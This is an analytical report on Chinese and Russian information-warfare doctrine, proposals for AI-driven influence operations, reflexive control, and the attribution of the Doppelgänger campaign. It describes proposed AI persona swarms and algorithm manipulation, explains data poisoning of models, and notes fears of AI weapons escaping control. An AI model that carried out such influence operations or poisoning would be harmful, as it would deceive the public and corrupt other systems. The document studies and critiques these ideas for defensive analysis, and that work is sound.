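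The vocabulary of the cognitive domain has far less official standing than the 2003 regulations. The PLA's dictionary of military terms dates from 2011, before the vocabulary became popular. The National Defense University's 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, a different book from the Academy of Military Sciences' work of the same title, lists space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence as the new domains of war, but not cognition. Most of the texts that foreigners quote are signed articles in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, or in specialist journals. "Taking the Pulse of Cognitive Domain Operations", published by the Academy of Military Sciences, lists eight characteristics of such operations. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, presents it as insight into the PLA's "possible strategic mindset".

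FPRI (2025), an American think tank, writes that "the PLA defines" AI-driven cognitive warfare as the systematic use of AI, big data and psychological operations to manipulate an enemy's perceptions and decisions. Unless the PLA adopted a definition in the 13 months after Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony, this summarizes what some of its theorists propose.

### Intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare is war in which AI manages information, speeds up decisions and runs weapons. In 2020 Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, summarized the PLA's modernization as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. The PLA first acquires modern weapons, then connects them and collects their data, then uses AI to handle the data and automate the weapons. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al.,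 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in PLA-related journals and newspapers. Most dealt with "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and many of the others with logistics.

Unlike cognitive domain operations, intelligentization has the leadership's public backing and a place in the budget. In March 2026 a military spokesman listed it among the defence spending priorities for the first time (Guo 2026, *国防支出首提“智能化”*, Global Times). A military expert told the Chinese newspaper that work on intelligentization had only just begun.

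It is less clear what the term commits the PLA to. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* had already made AI, autonomy and cognitive operations essential to Chinese strategy. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* calls the book a core textbook for senior officers. But a year after it appeared, Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found that the PLA had adopted neither a definition of the term nor a formal plan. The book's list of new domains also leaves out cognition, which makes it weak support for the cognitive part of Mayer's argument.

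The main Chinese texts differ in authority roughly as follows.

| Text | Who is behind it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Political work regulations, 2003 | Central Committee and Central Military Commission | The three warfares are an official military task |
| Xi's 2020 formula; 2026 defence spending plan | Party leader; military spokesman | Intelligentization is a goal with money behind it |
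| *Science of Military Strategy*, 2013 and 2020 | Academy of Military Sciences; National Defense University | What the PLA's main institutions teach |
| *PLA Daily* theory articles | Individual authors and the newspaper's editors | Which ideas are acceptable to discuss in public |
| Technical journal papers | Individual researchers, some with PLA funding | What specialists would like to build |

### From profile to feedback

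The last two kinds of text give the fullest accounts of how a cognitive operation would work. Together, they describe a cycle that begins with the audience.

The first step is profiling. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, examined all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Some writers in the newspaper compare information to ammunition, which has to suit its target. They want to copy Western advertisers, who use browsing histories and shopping records to choose what each customer sees. In June 2023, Chen Changxiao and colleagues proposed "personalized user portraits" as the basis for "precision cognitive attacks" on small groups or individuals. AI would do the sorting and infer people's preferences. SCSP's *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'*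 (2024) quotes a Chinese author who treats the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which political campaigns used data from millions of Facebook profiles, as proof that algorithms can sway politics. The scandal is poor evidence for that, since collecting people's data doesn't mean their votes changed.

Chinese authors give AI its clearest role in creating content. Li Bicheng, a researcher who spent his career at PLA institutions, complained in 2019 that Chinese posts ignored differences in personality, occupation and age, so they were easy to spot and delete. His co-author came from Base 311, the only PLA unit known to specialise in influence operations. Later authors expect generative AI to solve this problem, and one wrote in 2023 that it could also forge the face, voice and emotions of "political targets". Foreign languages are another obstacle. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cognitive Domain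 Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions* reports that the PLA has spent at least five years collecting foreign-language texts to train translation software, and that some PLA projects rely on Google Translate and DeepL.

Authors disagree about how to deliver influence content. Two writers in the journal *Military Correspondent* called in 2022 for "information bombing", in which bots would flood an enemy's social networks and drown out other voices. Chen and colleagues prefer a quieter method, in which AI feeds people material they find agreeable until society splits into small, closed groups. They argue that earlier campaigns had to attach themselves to trending topics, which was expensive and easy to detect. Some *PLA Daily* authors also propose manipulating recommendation algorithms so that deepfakes reach people's devices.

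The last step, reading the feedback, gets the least attention. The Chinese writers Takagi cites would use language models to analyse public opinion and write disinformation based on the results, which implies a cycle. Li's 2020 design joined content generation and delivery in a single system. *认知域作战中听觉刺激智能化系统模型建构应用研究* (2026), a Chinese research paper on sound in cognitive operations, describes a more explicit loop. Its model monitors soldiers' physiological and cognitive states and adjusts what they hear in real time. An operator on a foreign social network can't monitor users with sensors and would have to rely on likes, replies and deletions. Chinese companies have long experience of monitoring opinion at home. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes GoLaxy, a firm known for its AI propaganda tools, as one of many in that business.

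### How much the machine decides

Some Chinese authors describe AI that would act without a person directing each step. Li's 2019 article proposed a network of "intelligent agents", which TIME's *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023) describes as an army of fake personas controlled by AI. In April 2023, Zhou Zhongyuan and two co-authors from the defence electronics industry expected bots to post unprompted, answer other users and hold long conversations. Such bots would come close to the definition of an AI agent, but people would still choose the cause, because the three writers imagine someone first giving the bots "personalities, positions and tendencies".

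Chen and colleagues credit ChatGPT with "high autonomy" in analysing preferences, writing material and delivering it. In mid-2023 that was mostly wishful, since ChatGPT answered prompts and needed other software to run a network of accounts. The passage is therefore better evidence of their aims than of their capabilities. AI agents have since become far more capable, so such proposals are now easier to carry out.

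The Party's censorship gives the PLA a reason to keep people supervising AI propaganda. Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that Chinese experts asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 began and were told "China". An unsupervised propaganda agent might tell a foreign audience the same thing, and the official responsible would have to explain it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks fear of a backlash over such an answer could discourage the PLA from using generative AI for influence at all.

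Chinese officers have discussed loss of control over weapons more openly. Takagi found *PLA Daily* writers who expected AI to dominate battlefield decisions eventually, others who wanted a human to stay involved, and warnings that AI weapons could escape control or escalate a crisis. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of "uncontrolled AI agency" or escalation. Their sample was later and drew heavily on engineering journals, which may explain the difference. They say they can't tell whether officers lack interest, the discussion is in classified journals, or the PLA leaves the subject to civilian experts. They also concentrated on kill chains and logistics because earlier research had covered generative AI in cognitive warfare, so their finding is weak evidence about whether the PLA has considered persuasion agents.

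### China as the target

Chinese officials usually present cognitive warfare as something that others do to China. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, published an article on AI risks in the journal of the country's internet regulator. The first risk he listed was to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security". He accused hostile forces of using generative AI "to fabricate political rumors, spread harmful information, and incite confrontational sentiments", as quoted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen also cited two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

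The article also uses the vocabulary of the military theorists. *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, notes that Chen warned of "public opinion wars" and "cognitive war". He had already warned of AI-driven cognitive warfare in an earlier article, where he called online rumours the most common hazard, according to *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, Liu's report for the South China Morning Post.

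His ministry gives the public similar warnings. *Fact Check*, in the state magazine Beijing Review, relays the ministry's description of AI as a potential "ideological instigator" that could manipulate opinion and worsen social conflicts. It also explains data poisoning, the planting of false text in a model's training data, and cites research suggesting that as little as 0.01% false text can increase harmful outputs by 11.2%. Global Times (2025) carried a warning that AI rumours are most dangerous in the first stage of a sensitive incident, when emotions are high and facts are scarce. The warning is sensible in any country, but that stage is also when a government that censors news has most reason to discredit unofficial accounts.

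Some Chinese scholars speak of "national cognitive security". According to a summary by the Indian defence institute IDSA (2024), the Chinese author Meng proposes an "ideological defence line" to protect the population's thinking against deepfakes, bots and targeted algorithms. The line is also meant to protect the political establishment and stop any hostile narrative, so an accurate foreign report on a protest could count as an attack. The European Union's term, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), depends on whether the sender behaves deceptively. Chinese and European counts of foreign manipulation would therefore not measure the same thing.

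PLA researchers' fear of American influence operations appears to be genuine, and it has some basis. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that they widely believed the United States was developing AI influence tools or already using them on China. They often cite press reports of American covert campaigns, including a 2022 report on a Pentagon review of its clandestine psychological operations. In a 2023 commentary for a PLA social media brand, translated in ChinaTalk's *The PLA on Generative AI*, Wang Wenbo treated the CIA's plan to use generative AI as almost an open admission of hostile intent.

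Chinese writers also use this sense of threat to justify attack. The 2022 call for information bombing presented bots as a reply to Western smears. *大国博弈中的认知战* (Wang and Ding, 2026), by two researchers at a Beijing think tank, similarly moves from an account of Western cognitive warfare against China to a proposal for a Chinese system. The Pentagon's 2023 report on China's military concluded that Beijing regards operations against perceived subversion as defensive. An analyst who looks only for openly aggressive language would therefore miss some of the clearest proposals.

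### Reading intent from published theory

Foreign analysts judge a Chinese text partly by its author's career. Li Bicheng is now a professor at a civilian university, but he still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA money. In 2018, researchers at Base 311 published an article on the equipment needed for cognitive operations that discussed social media platforms popular in Taiwan. Taiwan later accused the PLA of interfering in its 2018 elections. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the article probably reflected preparations for that interference. The timing and subject are suggestive, but Taiwan published no specific evidence for its accusation.

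The main objection to relying on these writings is that they may be aspirational. Researchers in any military publish to win funding and promotion, and bold proposals can help them get both. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggests that Chinese officials may fund ineffective influence work because they think Xi wants it. He also found two authors who had republished the same 2023 articles under new titles, so counting publications can overstate how many people hold a view.

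Translation can also change the meaning. "Mind superiority" sounds like an ordinary military advantage, whereas "brain control", a common phrase in English translations of such writing, sounds like science fiction. Sinification's *America's Cognitive Warfare Against China* translates a scholar's definition of cognitive warfare and renders one of its terms, *zhinengzhan*, as "intelligence operations". The Chinese word for intelligence here is the one used in "artificial intelligence", not the one for spying, so an English reader could easily miss the reference to AI. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *2020 Science of Military Strategy* is an automated translation, and the institute warns readers to expect errors.

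Even a good translation can mislead if its introduction overstates the original. Cowhig (2026) introduces his translation of Chen Yixin's article by describing networks that produce "persuasive, differentiated and apparently human discourse" on an industrial scale, which sounds like an AI swarm. The sentence Martin quotes from Chen refers only to rumours and harmful information produced cheaply and in large quantities. Anyone citing the minister on autonomous persuasion should rely on his article rather than Cowhig's introduction.

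Selective quotation is harder to notice. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War* opens with a 2020 passage from Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, on the coming "battle for brain control". It then asserts that the Party is fighting a world war, largely in its adversaries' minds. Takagi's count gives a better sense of proportion. Of the roughly 370 theory articles in *PLA Daily* in 2023, 132 discussed military AI, and only 14 of those dealt with cognitive operations, compared with 40 on military decisions. Specialists in influence also publish elsewhere, so the count probably understates their activity. Still, a reader could easily assemble an alarming collection of quotations from those 14 articles, which make up less than 4% of the total.

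In February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga knew of no direct evidence that the PLA had adopted generative AI for influence operations. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a 2026 study from Georgetown University's CSET, found PLA requests for technology to generate and detect deepfakes. Takagi (2026) judges in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* that the most ambitious ideas, such as directly manipulating senior leaders, remain largely theoretical, and that PLA authors write mainly about mass persuasion. The requests for deepfake tools fit that more modest aim. They show that a military buyer wanted the tools, but not that anyone delivered or used them.

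## What Russian doctrine says about information confrontation

"Information confrontation" (*informatsionnoye protivoborstvo*) is the Russian term for the struggle between states over information, including both attacks on computers and attempts to influence people. The term appears in strategy documents that Russia's president has approved, whereas Chinese officers have promoted the "cognitive domain" mainly in articles. The Russian documents describe at length what Russian officials fear from foreign information operations, and only briefly what Russia might do itself.

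*No Water's Edge* (Wilde and Sherman, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment paper, finds no single, cohesive Russian doctrine for information warfare since Vladimir Putin came to power. The ideas are spread across information security doctrines, military doctrines and foreign policy concepts. Two of the most important documents are the 2016 Information Security Doctrine and the 2021 National Security Strategy, and officials are working on replacements for both. *The Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* (Kamusella, 2026) still treated the 2016 doctrine as current in August 2026. On 9 November, the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, Alexei Shevtsov, announced a new edition of the strategy for 2027, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti.

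### Networks and minds

Russia's 2000 military doctrine named hostile "information-technical" and "information-psychological" operations as a single external threat. Technical operations act on networks, computers and communications, while psychological operations act on people's beliefs and feelings. Two Russian theorists cited in *Information Warfare in a Multipolar World* use the same division. They prefer "confrontation" to "war" because they consider "information war" only a metaphor.

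The Russian armed forces use the term "information war". The Defence Ministry's 2011 *Conceptual Views Regarding the Activities of the Armed Forces* defines it as a confrontation between states in the information space. Its aims are to damage critical systems, undermine the opponent's political, economic and social order, destabilise its society by working on the population's minds, and force its government to take decisions that suit the attacker. A translation hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre calls the work on people's minds "massive brainwashing", whereas Kamusella calls it "mass psychological influence". The translators of the NATO-hosted version warn that parts of it may be wrong, so the word "brainwashing" is weak evidence of how Russian officers think.

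Suppose an attacker takes a bank's website offline and then spreads a rumour that the bank has run out of money. Under the 2011 definition, this is one operation. Krewson and Clarke's proposal for NATO would split it between cyber staff and information operations staff, and in many Western governments separate agencies would investigate the outage and the rumour. An analyst who sees only the rumour may dismiss it as weak propaganda, even though the outage makes it believable.

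Information confrontation has no clear starting point. CNA (2021), an American research organisation, chose the term as the best name for Russian cyber activity and placed that activity between interstate harmony and overt conflict, much like the gray zone. According to RAND's *Rivalry in the Information Sphere*, however, Russia sees itself as constantly in information confrontation with the West, so there is no earlier period of ordinary competition. American analysts look for the moment when a rival's conduct becomes hostile enough to count as confrontation, but Russian planners may believe that moment passed long ago.

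### Russia as the target

The Russian Federation's (2016) doctrine defines information security as protecting the individual, society and the state against internal and external information threats. Western specialists normally use the term to mean keeping systems and data confidential, intact and available. The threats listed in the doctrine include foreign intelligence services that use "information and psychological tools" to destabilise other countries, with the help of religious, ethnic and human rights organisations. They also include "biased assessments" of Russian policy in foreign media, and pressure on young Russians that erodes traditional spiritual and moral values. An accurate, openly published article could therefore count as a threat if Russian officials considered it biased, as it could under the "ideological defence line" that Meng proposes for China.

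The 2021 strategy makes similar accusations and extends them to technology companies. It describes global internet firms as channels for false information and illegal protests, and accuses transnational corporations of censoring users and imposing a distorted view of history for political reasons. Its stated aim for information security is to strengthen Russia's sovereignty in the information space. Pynnöniemi, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, had already found that the 2016 doctrine, like earlier documents, presented Russia as a besieged fortress.

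Much of this outlook dates from the First Chechen War of 1994–1996, when independent reporters showed Russians the army's failures and civilian deaths. Emil Pain, a former adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, later wrote that the military concluded it had lost the information war to the Chechen resistance. Later events strengthened the belief that foreign powers could use information to bring down a government. Kamusella lists the Arab Spring, the Russian protests of 2011–2012 and the Ukrainian revolution of 2013–2014.

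Wilde and Sherman argue that Moscow's information war is mainly about keeping the regime in power, and that it is "as much a counterinsurgency as an expeditionary strategy". One of their examples is the KGB's campaign in the mid-1970s against the exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn in Zurich. The agency mounted at least 20 operations across three directorates to discredit him and infiltrate his circle, but the effort was largely wasted. Although the campaign took place abroad, the KGB's chairman, Yury Andropov, was worried about dissent at home. Wilde and Sherman advise Western governments not to assume that they are Russia's main antagonists, which could feed Moscow's insecurity and exaggerate its power.

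Their reading explains Russia's motives better than it predicts its conduct. A government that sincerely believes it is under attack may still attack others, and the Russian texts allow for this. The 2016 doctrine calls for upgrading the "forces and means of information confrontation", in a clause about the armed forces' own security. The 2021 strategy also lists developing these forces as a task. Kamusella notes that the 2016 Foreign Policy Concept sought both to defend against information threats and to gain effective means of influencing foreign public opinion.

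The 2011 *Conceptual Views* says that, to prevent conflicts, the armed forces should explain a conflict's causes to the world and form the "necessary public opinion", which means orienting and mobilising that opinion so that the organisers of the conflict cannot easily escalate. Russian planners could describe a campaign to weaken foreign support for Ukraine in these terms, as a way to limit a war that others had caused.

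*Conceptual Views* also commits the armed forces to non-interference in other states' affairs, but the text was a poor guide to what Russia would do. Less than three years later, as de Kievit recalls in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*, "little green men" appeared in Crimea, and Russian units then fought intermittently in the Donbas for eight years while Putin denied any involvement.

Russian diplomats have also tried to turn the defensive view into international rules. They introduced a resolution on information security at the United Nations in 1998. The 2011 document calls for a UN treaty and defines information weapons as any technologies, means and methods used to wage information war. A treaty built on that definition could restrict broadcasting and journalism as well as malware, which would suit a government that wants to control what its citizens read.

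### Reflexive control

Reflexive control is a Soviet theory about getting opponents to choose what you want without feeling coerced. Vladimir Lefebvre, who developed it, described it as a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions to another", according to Thomas (2004), an American specialist in Russian military thought. Wilde and Sherman quote a similar definition, in which the controller secretly influences an opponent's view of the situation, goals or doctrine.

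In a simple example with two invented countries, Blue has two undersea cables, one in the north and one in the south, and a single patrol ship. Red wants to tap the southern cable. Blue believes there is a 40% chance that Red will go north and a 60% chance it will go south, so the ship guards the south. Red therefore needs to raise Blue's estimate for the north above 50%.

Red forges a memo about an operation in the north and lets Blue's spies find it. Suppose Blue initially believes there is a 40% chance that the target is in the north and a 60% chance that it is in the south. Blue also believes that a memo like this would surface 40% of the time if the north were the target, and 10% of the time if it were not. Multiplying these chances gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the north and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the south, so Blue now believes there is a 0.16 / 0.22, or about 73%, chance that the target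 is in the north. Blue sends its ship north, and Red taps the southern cable.

| What Blue believes about the memo | Chance it surfaces if the target is north / south | Blue's new estimate for the north | Where the ship goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is probably a genuine leak | 40% / 10% | 73% | North |
| Red would plant it whatever the target was | 40% / 40% | 40% | South |
| Red plants memos to divert attention | 10% / 40% | 14% | South |

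Blue reasons correctly from its own assumptions in every row. Red has changed the evidence Blue reasons from, but not what Blue wants. The memo fails if Blue suspects it was planted. If Blue is sure that Red's leaks are diversions, Red can leak a genuine plan to go north and expect Blue to ignore it. Reflexive control therefore requires an accurate picture of how the opponent interprets information, but the information itself can be true. The word "reflexive" refers to this modelling of the opponent's thinking.

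The Soviet Union tried something similar in 1965, when it paraded a GR-1 missile through Red Square. The missile was a dummy from a project the Soviets had abandoned the year before, and they planted further false evidence to mislead Western intelligence.

Other cases are much harder to establish. Wilde and Sherman report that many Russians regard the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for space-based missile defences, as a masterful use of reflexive control that tricked the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. Proving this would require evidence that the programme caused the spending and that American officials intended it to. Governments often waste money in response to a rival without the rival having planned it.

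The theory encourages this kind of suspicion. Wilde and Sherman argue that people who believe they can steer their opponents also tend to assume their opponents are steering them. They quote Russian researchers who attributed the popular revolutions of the social media age to Western elites controlling the flow of information. An official who thinks this way will see foreign planning in a protest that began over local grievances.

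Western analysts can make the same mistake about Russia. Almost any error by a government at odds with Moscow can be made to look like successful reflexive control after the event. To show that reflexive control worked, an analyst would need to know what Moscow wanted, what the other government believed before and after, and what it would otherwise have done. US European Command sponsored a later study, Thomas's *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (2019), but American interest in the theory does not show how often Russian officers use it. Reflexive control does not appear in the 2011 definition of information war or among the terms defined in the 2016 doctrine. Russia's record in Ukraine also suggests limits, since a controller's picture of an opponent stops being useful when the opponent changes. Kamusella finds that Russian cyber and information operations there caused serious disruption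 but often fell short of pre-war expectations, because Ukrainian institutions and their partners adapted quickly.

### AI as a foreign influence

Official Russian texts mention AI mainly as something to control at home. The 2016 doctrine lists AI as neither a threat nor an objective. The 2021 strategy calls for using AI and quantum computing to protect information better.

In March 2026, Russian officials proposed restricting foreign AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to protect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", according to Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026). In July the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a law that creates categories of "sovereign" and "national" AI models. The Russian technology site CNews presented the law in a headline as supporting the same values. Kamusella,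 who dates the final law to 26 July, reports that it lets the government require approved Russian models for some purposes and opens state data for their development. He calls this a plausible next layer of the information security doctrine, in which the state moves from controlling networks and content to shaping how models behave.

On 10 July Putin discussed threats to information security from new technologies with the Security Council, including the defence minister and the head of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Duma had just passed the law, but the Kremlin's notice of the meeting does not mention AI, so it is weak evidence of an AI policy.

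The Security Council is also drafting a new information security doctrine. *Russia considers email, smartphones, and satellite internet to be "security threats"*, published by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, reports that the draft describes Western technologies as tools of destructive influence. Ukrinform's *Kremlin plans to establish total control over IT sector* attributes similar remarks to Dmitry Gribkov, an aide to the council's secretary. The draft's stated purpose, to strengthen Russian sovereignty in the information sphere, is nearly identical to that of the 2021 strategy. Shevtsov told reporters much the same in June, according to Interfax.

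*The kremlin Is Preparing a New Doctrine of Digital Control* (2026), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, adds that the new version would extend state oversight to AI. The service has a wartime interest in presenting Moscow as repressive, but the claim is consistent with the July law. Ukrinform also quotes the service's total of 37,100 hours of deliberate internet shutdowns in Russia in 2025. A year has 8,760 hours, so the total must add together many separate shutdowns and cannot be the time any one Russian spent offline.

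These statements concern what foreign AI might do to Russians and how the state should control AI at home. None describes using AI agents to persuade people abroad, but public documents written in defensive language would probably leave out such plans. Military journals are a better place than presidential decrees to start looking for Russian equivalents of the PLA authors' proposals.

### The "Gerasimov Doctrine" and other shortcuts

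The "Gerasimov Doctrine", named after Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, is often mistaken for an official Russian plan for combining political, informational and military pressure. *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad* (Saíz Lasheras, 2025) lists it, along with "hybrid warfare", among the terms that writers on Russian military thought misuse, and distinguishes it from reflexive control, which has its own scientific tradition.

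The term "Gerasimov doctrine" is misleading because a Russian doctrine is a formal document that the president approves, and none carries Gerasimov's name. A general's views on modern war are evidence of what senior officers discuss, as signed articles in *PLA Daily* are in China, but they do not commit the state to anything. Readers who take them for a master plan will tend to see every later Russian action as a step in it and will struggle to notice improvisation or failure.

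The error still occurs in less obvious forms. The Small Wars Journal article on AI and traditional values treats the proposed AI restrictions as the latest expression of "a military doctrine" documented in Russia's authoritative military publications. It traces the idea that forming values and collective identity is a primary security battlefield back to at least 2014. This is useful evidence that officers have held the idea for years. But a journal article does not become doctrine because a later law resembles it, and the officials who wrote the AI proposal may also have had commercial or political reasons.

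Even a real doctrine is of limited use as evidence. Kamusella points out that the 2016 text is neither a criminal code nor an operational order, and warns that a cyberattack or influence campaign can fit the doctrine without anyone having ordered it under a particular clause. For example, the International Burke Institute's index of national "sovereignty", which favoured Russia, fits the Kremlin's vocabulary almost perfectly. But somebody seeking a Russian government contract, a sincere supporter and an intelligence officer would all choose that vocabulary, so the fit does not help to tell them apart.

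Russian texts are more useful for understanding what officials count as an attack. Vidal (2023), in *Enemy at the Gates*, warns that analysts who project their own concepts onto a foreign adversary risk inaccurate assessments, and recommends studying the adversary's strategic culture. For example, a Western government may see funding independent Russian-language journalism as ordinary support for a free press, but Russian officials could classify it as information pressure under the 2016 doctrine and feel entitled to respond. An analyst who knows this can anticipate a reaction, although not its form.

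The form a campaign takes often depends on people the doctrines do not mention. Private contractors such as the Social Design Agency and website operations such as the Pravda network produce much of the material that Western investigators study. A contractor may promise more than it can deliver or choose targets that please a client, and its work may have little to do with any theory of reflexive control. Attributing a campaign to the Russian state therefore requires evidence that doctrine can't provide about the people who ran it, such as payments, instructions or shared infrastructure.

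## How influence operations are detected and attributed

Detection means noticing that posts, accounts or websites belong to one organised operation, and attribution means judging who is behind it. Doppelgänger, a campaign of cloned news sites that the Moscow contractor Social Design Agency (SDA) helped to run from 2022, is one of the few cases in which outsiders can follow the whole process. Journalists, researchers and French, EU and American authorities published their findings at different stages. A detailed account of who gave the orders came nearly 26 months after the first public warning.

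### From a fake poll to a seizure warrant

On 11 July 2022 the news agency RBC-Ukraine warned its readers about a copy of its website that was running a poll on whether people would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. Eleven days later a fake version of the German tabloid Bild reported that 68% of Ukrainian respondents had chosen Russia. In late August the German news site T-Online exposed part of the network of fake sites, which prompted the research group EU DisinfoLab to start investigating on 30 August.

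Four weeks later, Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) published the group's findings in *Doppelganger*. Working entirely from open sources, including Meta's public library of advertisements, they had found more than 50 domain names that imitated 17 news outlets. The operators had copied the outlets' designs. A fake article opened only for readers who followed its exact link, and most other visitors landed on the real newspaper. Some German articles opened only for readers in Germany, while everyone else got a Grimm brothers tale. In the companion report on the infrastructure, *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*, the Swedish digital security foundation Qurium traced both methods of hiding the articles to commercial software from Keitaro, a company registered in Estonia.

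Several clues pointed to Russia. The operators had bought some of the domains through a Russian registrar and made videos on computers with Russian settings. One computer was set to GMT+8, the time zone of Irkutsk but also of Beijing and Singapore. The articles also followed the Kremlin's line on Ukraine. Alaphilippe and colleagues declined to name a culprit because they could not entirely rule out a false flag, in which someone posing as Russian had planted these clues.

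On 13 June 2023 France publicly accused Russia of running the campaign. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spoofs French media and government websites* reports that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, had identified more than 350 fake domains. VIGINUM also found that the operators had mistakenly redirected the administrator's login page of War on Fakes, a bogus Russian fact-checking site, to a domain linked to Reliable Recent News (RRN), another outlet in the campaign. The man who had updated War on Fakes' registration was known to have worked at ANO Dialog, an organisation created under the supervision of Russia's Presidential Administration. In July the European Union sanctioned seven people and five organisations, including SDA, its sister company Structura and ANO Dialog.

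The fullest public account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), in which an FBI agent asked a federal court for permission to seize 32 domains. The agent had to show probable cause, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The alleged offences were money laundering, through payments that benefited people under sanctions, and trafficking in counterfeit goods, through copied trademarks, but not propaganda itself. This affected what the public saw, because the agent had to show that money had entered the United States from abroad but not that anyone had believed the articles.

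The campaign continued after it was exposed. A week after VIGINUM published its report, someone leased a new domain for RRN. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026), a study by a company that sells domain data, describes the network as operating continuously from 2022 through 2026.

### What each kind of evidence added

The behaviour of the Facebook accounts showed that somebody had organised the campaign, but it did not identify the organiser, because a commercial spammer might have used the same methods. The operators created pages in bulk, used each one to advertise fake articles and then abandoned it. Fake profiles with AI-generated faces added links in the comments under other pages.

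Registrar records led the FBI to four invented customers who had leased domains imitating many of the same newspapers. All four imitated Der Spiegel, and three imitated Bild. An FBI agent linked the accounts of five other invented customers to RRN and similar outlets. Those five had logged in to the registrar Namecheap from one rented server in Estonia, and on at least four occasions more than one of them had used the server at about the same time. The agent considered this significant because only the person who rents such a server, or someone that person lets in, can use it.

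Login times were weaker evidence. Most logins fell roughly within Moscow business hours, but Istanbul and Nairobi share Moscow's time zone, and one customer leased a domain at 4:22 a.m. Moscow time. The agent also treated the layers of rented servers that hid the operators' location as typical of state-backed work, although the same affidavit notes that ordinary cybercriminals often do the same.

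Analysts traced the payments to a middleman. The four customers had paid two registrars in cryptocurrency from a group of wallets, which were funded by an account at a currency exchange. The account's owner, whom the agent calls Konstantin, had given the exchange Russian identity documents and had logged in only from Russia. But when US officials interviewed him in March 2024, he said he moved money for people he had no direct contact with. This evidence helped to establish that the funds came from abroad, which the money laundering charge required, but it did not identify who had paid him.

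Records from email providers were more specific. Websites store small files called cookies in a user's browser, and when two accounts share cookies, somebody has probably used both on the same device. The FBI used shared cookies to connect an SDA employee's email account to the account of Journalisten Freikorps, one of the campaign's invented German outlets. OpenAI's records led to five email accounts used to register for its services. One of these shared cookies with 37 other accounts, almost all named after the campaign's fake media brands.

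The most important evidence came from SDA's own files, which the FBI obtained before June 2024. Unlike login times, these files connect the company to the content. They included at least 27 translation invoices. One from December 2023 listed a file called "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles", and an article with almost the same headline appeared on a fake Washington Post site.

SDA's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, had also taken notes at about 20 meetings of the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. One note reads, "They are expecting fake news from us every day." The notes describe a senior figure called "SVK", who commented on propaganda ideas and received articles for review. The agent concluded from the initials, the context and other records that SVK was Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff.

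These notes are strong evidence of who directed the work, since Gambashidze had little reason to invent instructions in private. SDA's claims of success are less reliable. In one internal document, SDA boasts that Western countries are "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project", but a contractor hoping for more money would be likely to write that.

The agent lists personal observation, training and experience, seized records, legal process, and information from other agents and witnesses as sources. The list does not include intercepted communications, and the published case does not depend on them. The agent also states that the affidavit leaves out some of what the FBI knew, so American intelligence services may or may not have had intercepts that confirmed Kiriyenko's role.

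### Sorting the evidence

Investigators use shared frameworks to compare cases and check one another's reasoning. A common framework separates actor, behaviour and content. In the Doppelgänger campaign, the actors were SDA and its partners, the behaviour was cloning and concealment, and the content was pro-Russian articles. Content is usually visible from the start, while the actor may take years to identify. Classifying a campaign by content alone could wrongly include people who sincerely share Moscow's opinions.

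*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical evidence, such as domains and payments, from behavioural evidence about methods and contextual evidence about narratives, timing and politics. It also classifies each kind by whether it comes from open, commercial or classified sources. A separate legal and ethical assessment covers whether naming someone is proportionate and whether it would expose a source. The report comes from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga and a Ukrainian government centre, but does not represent NATO's official view.

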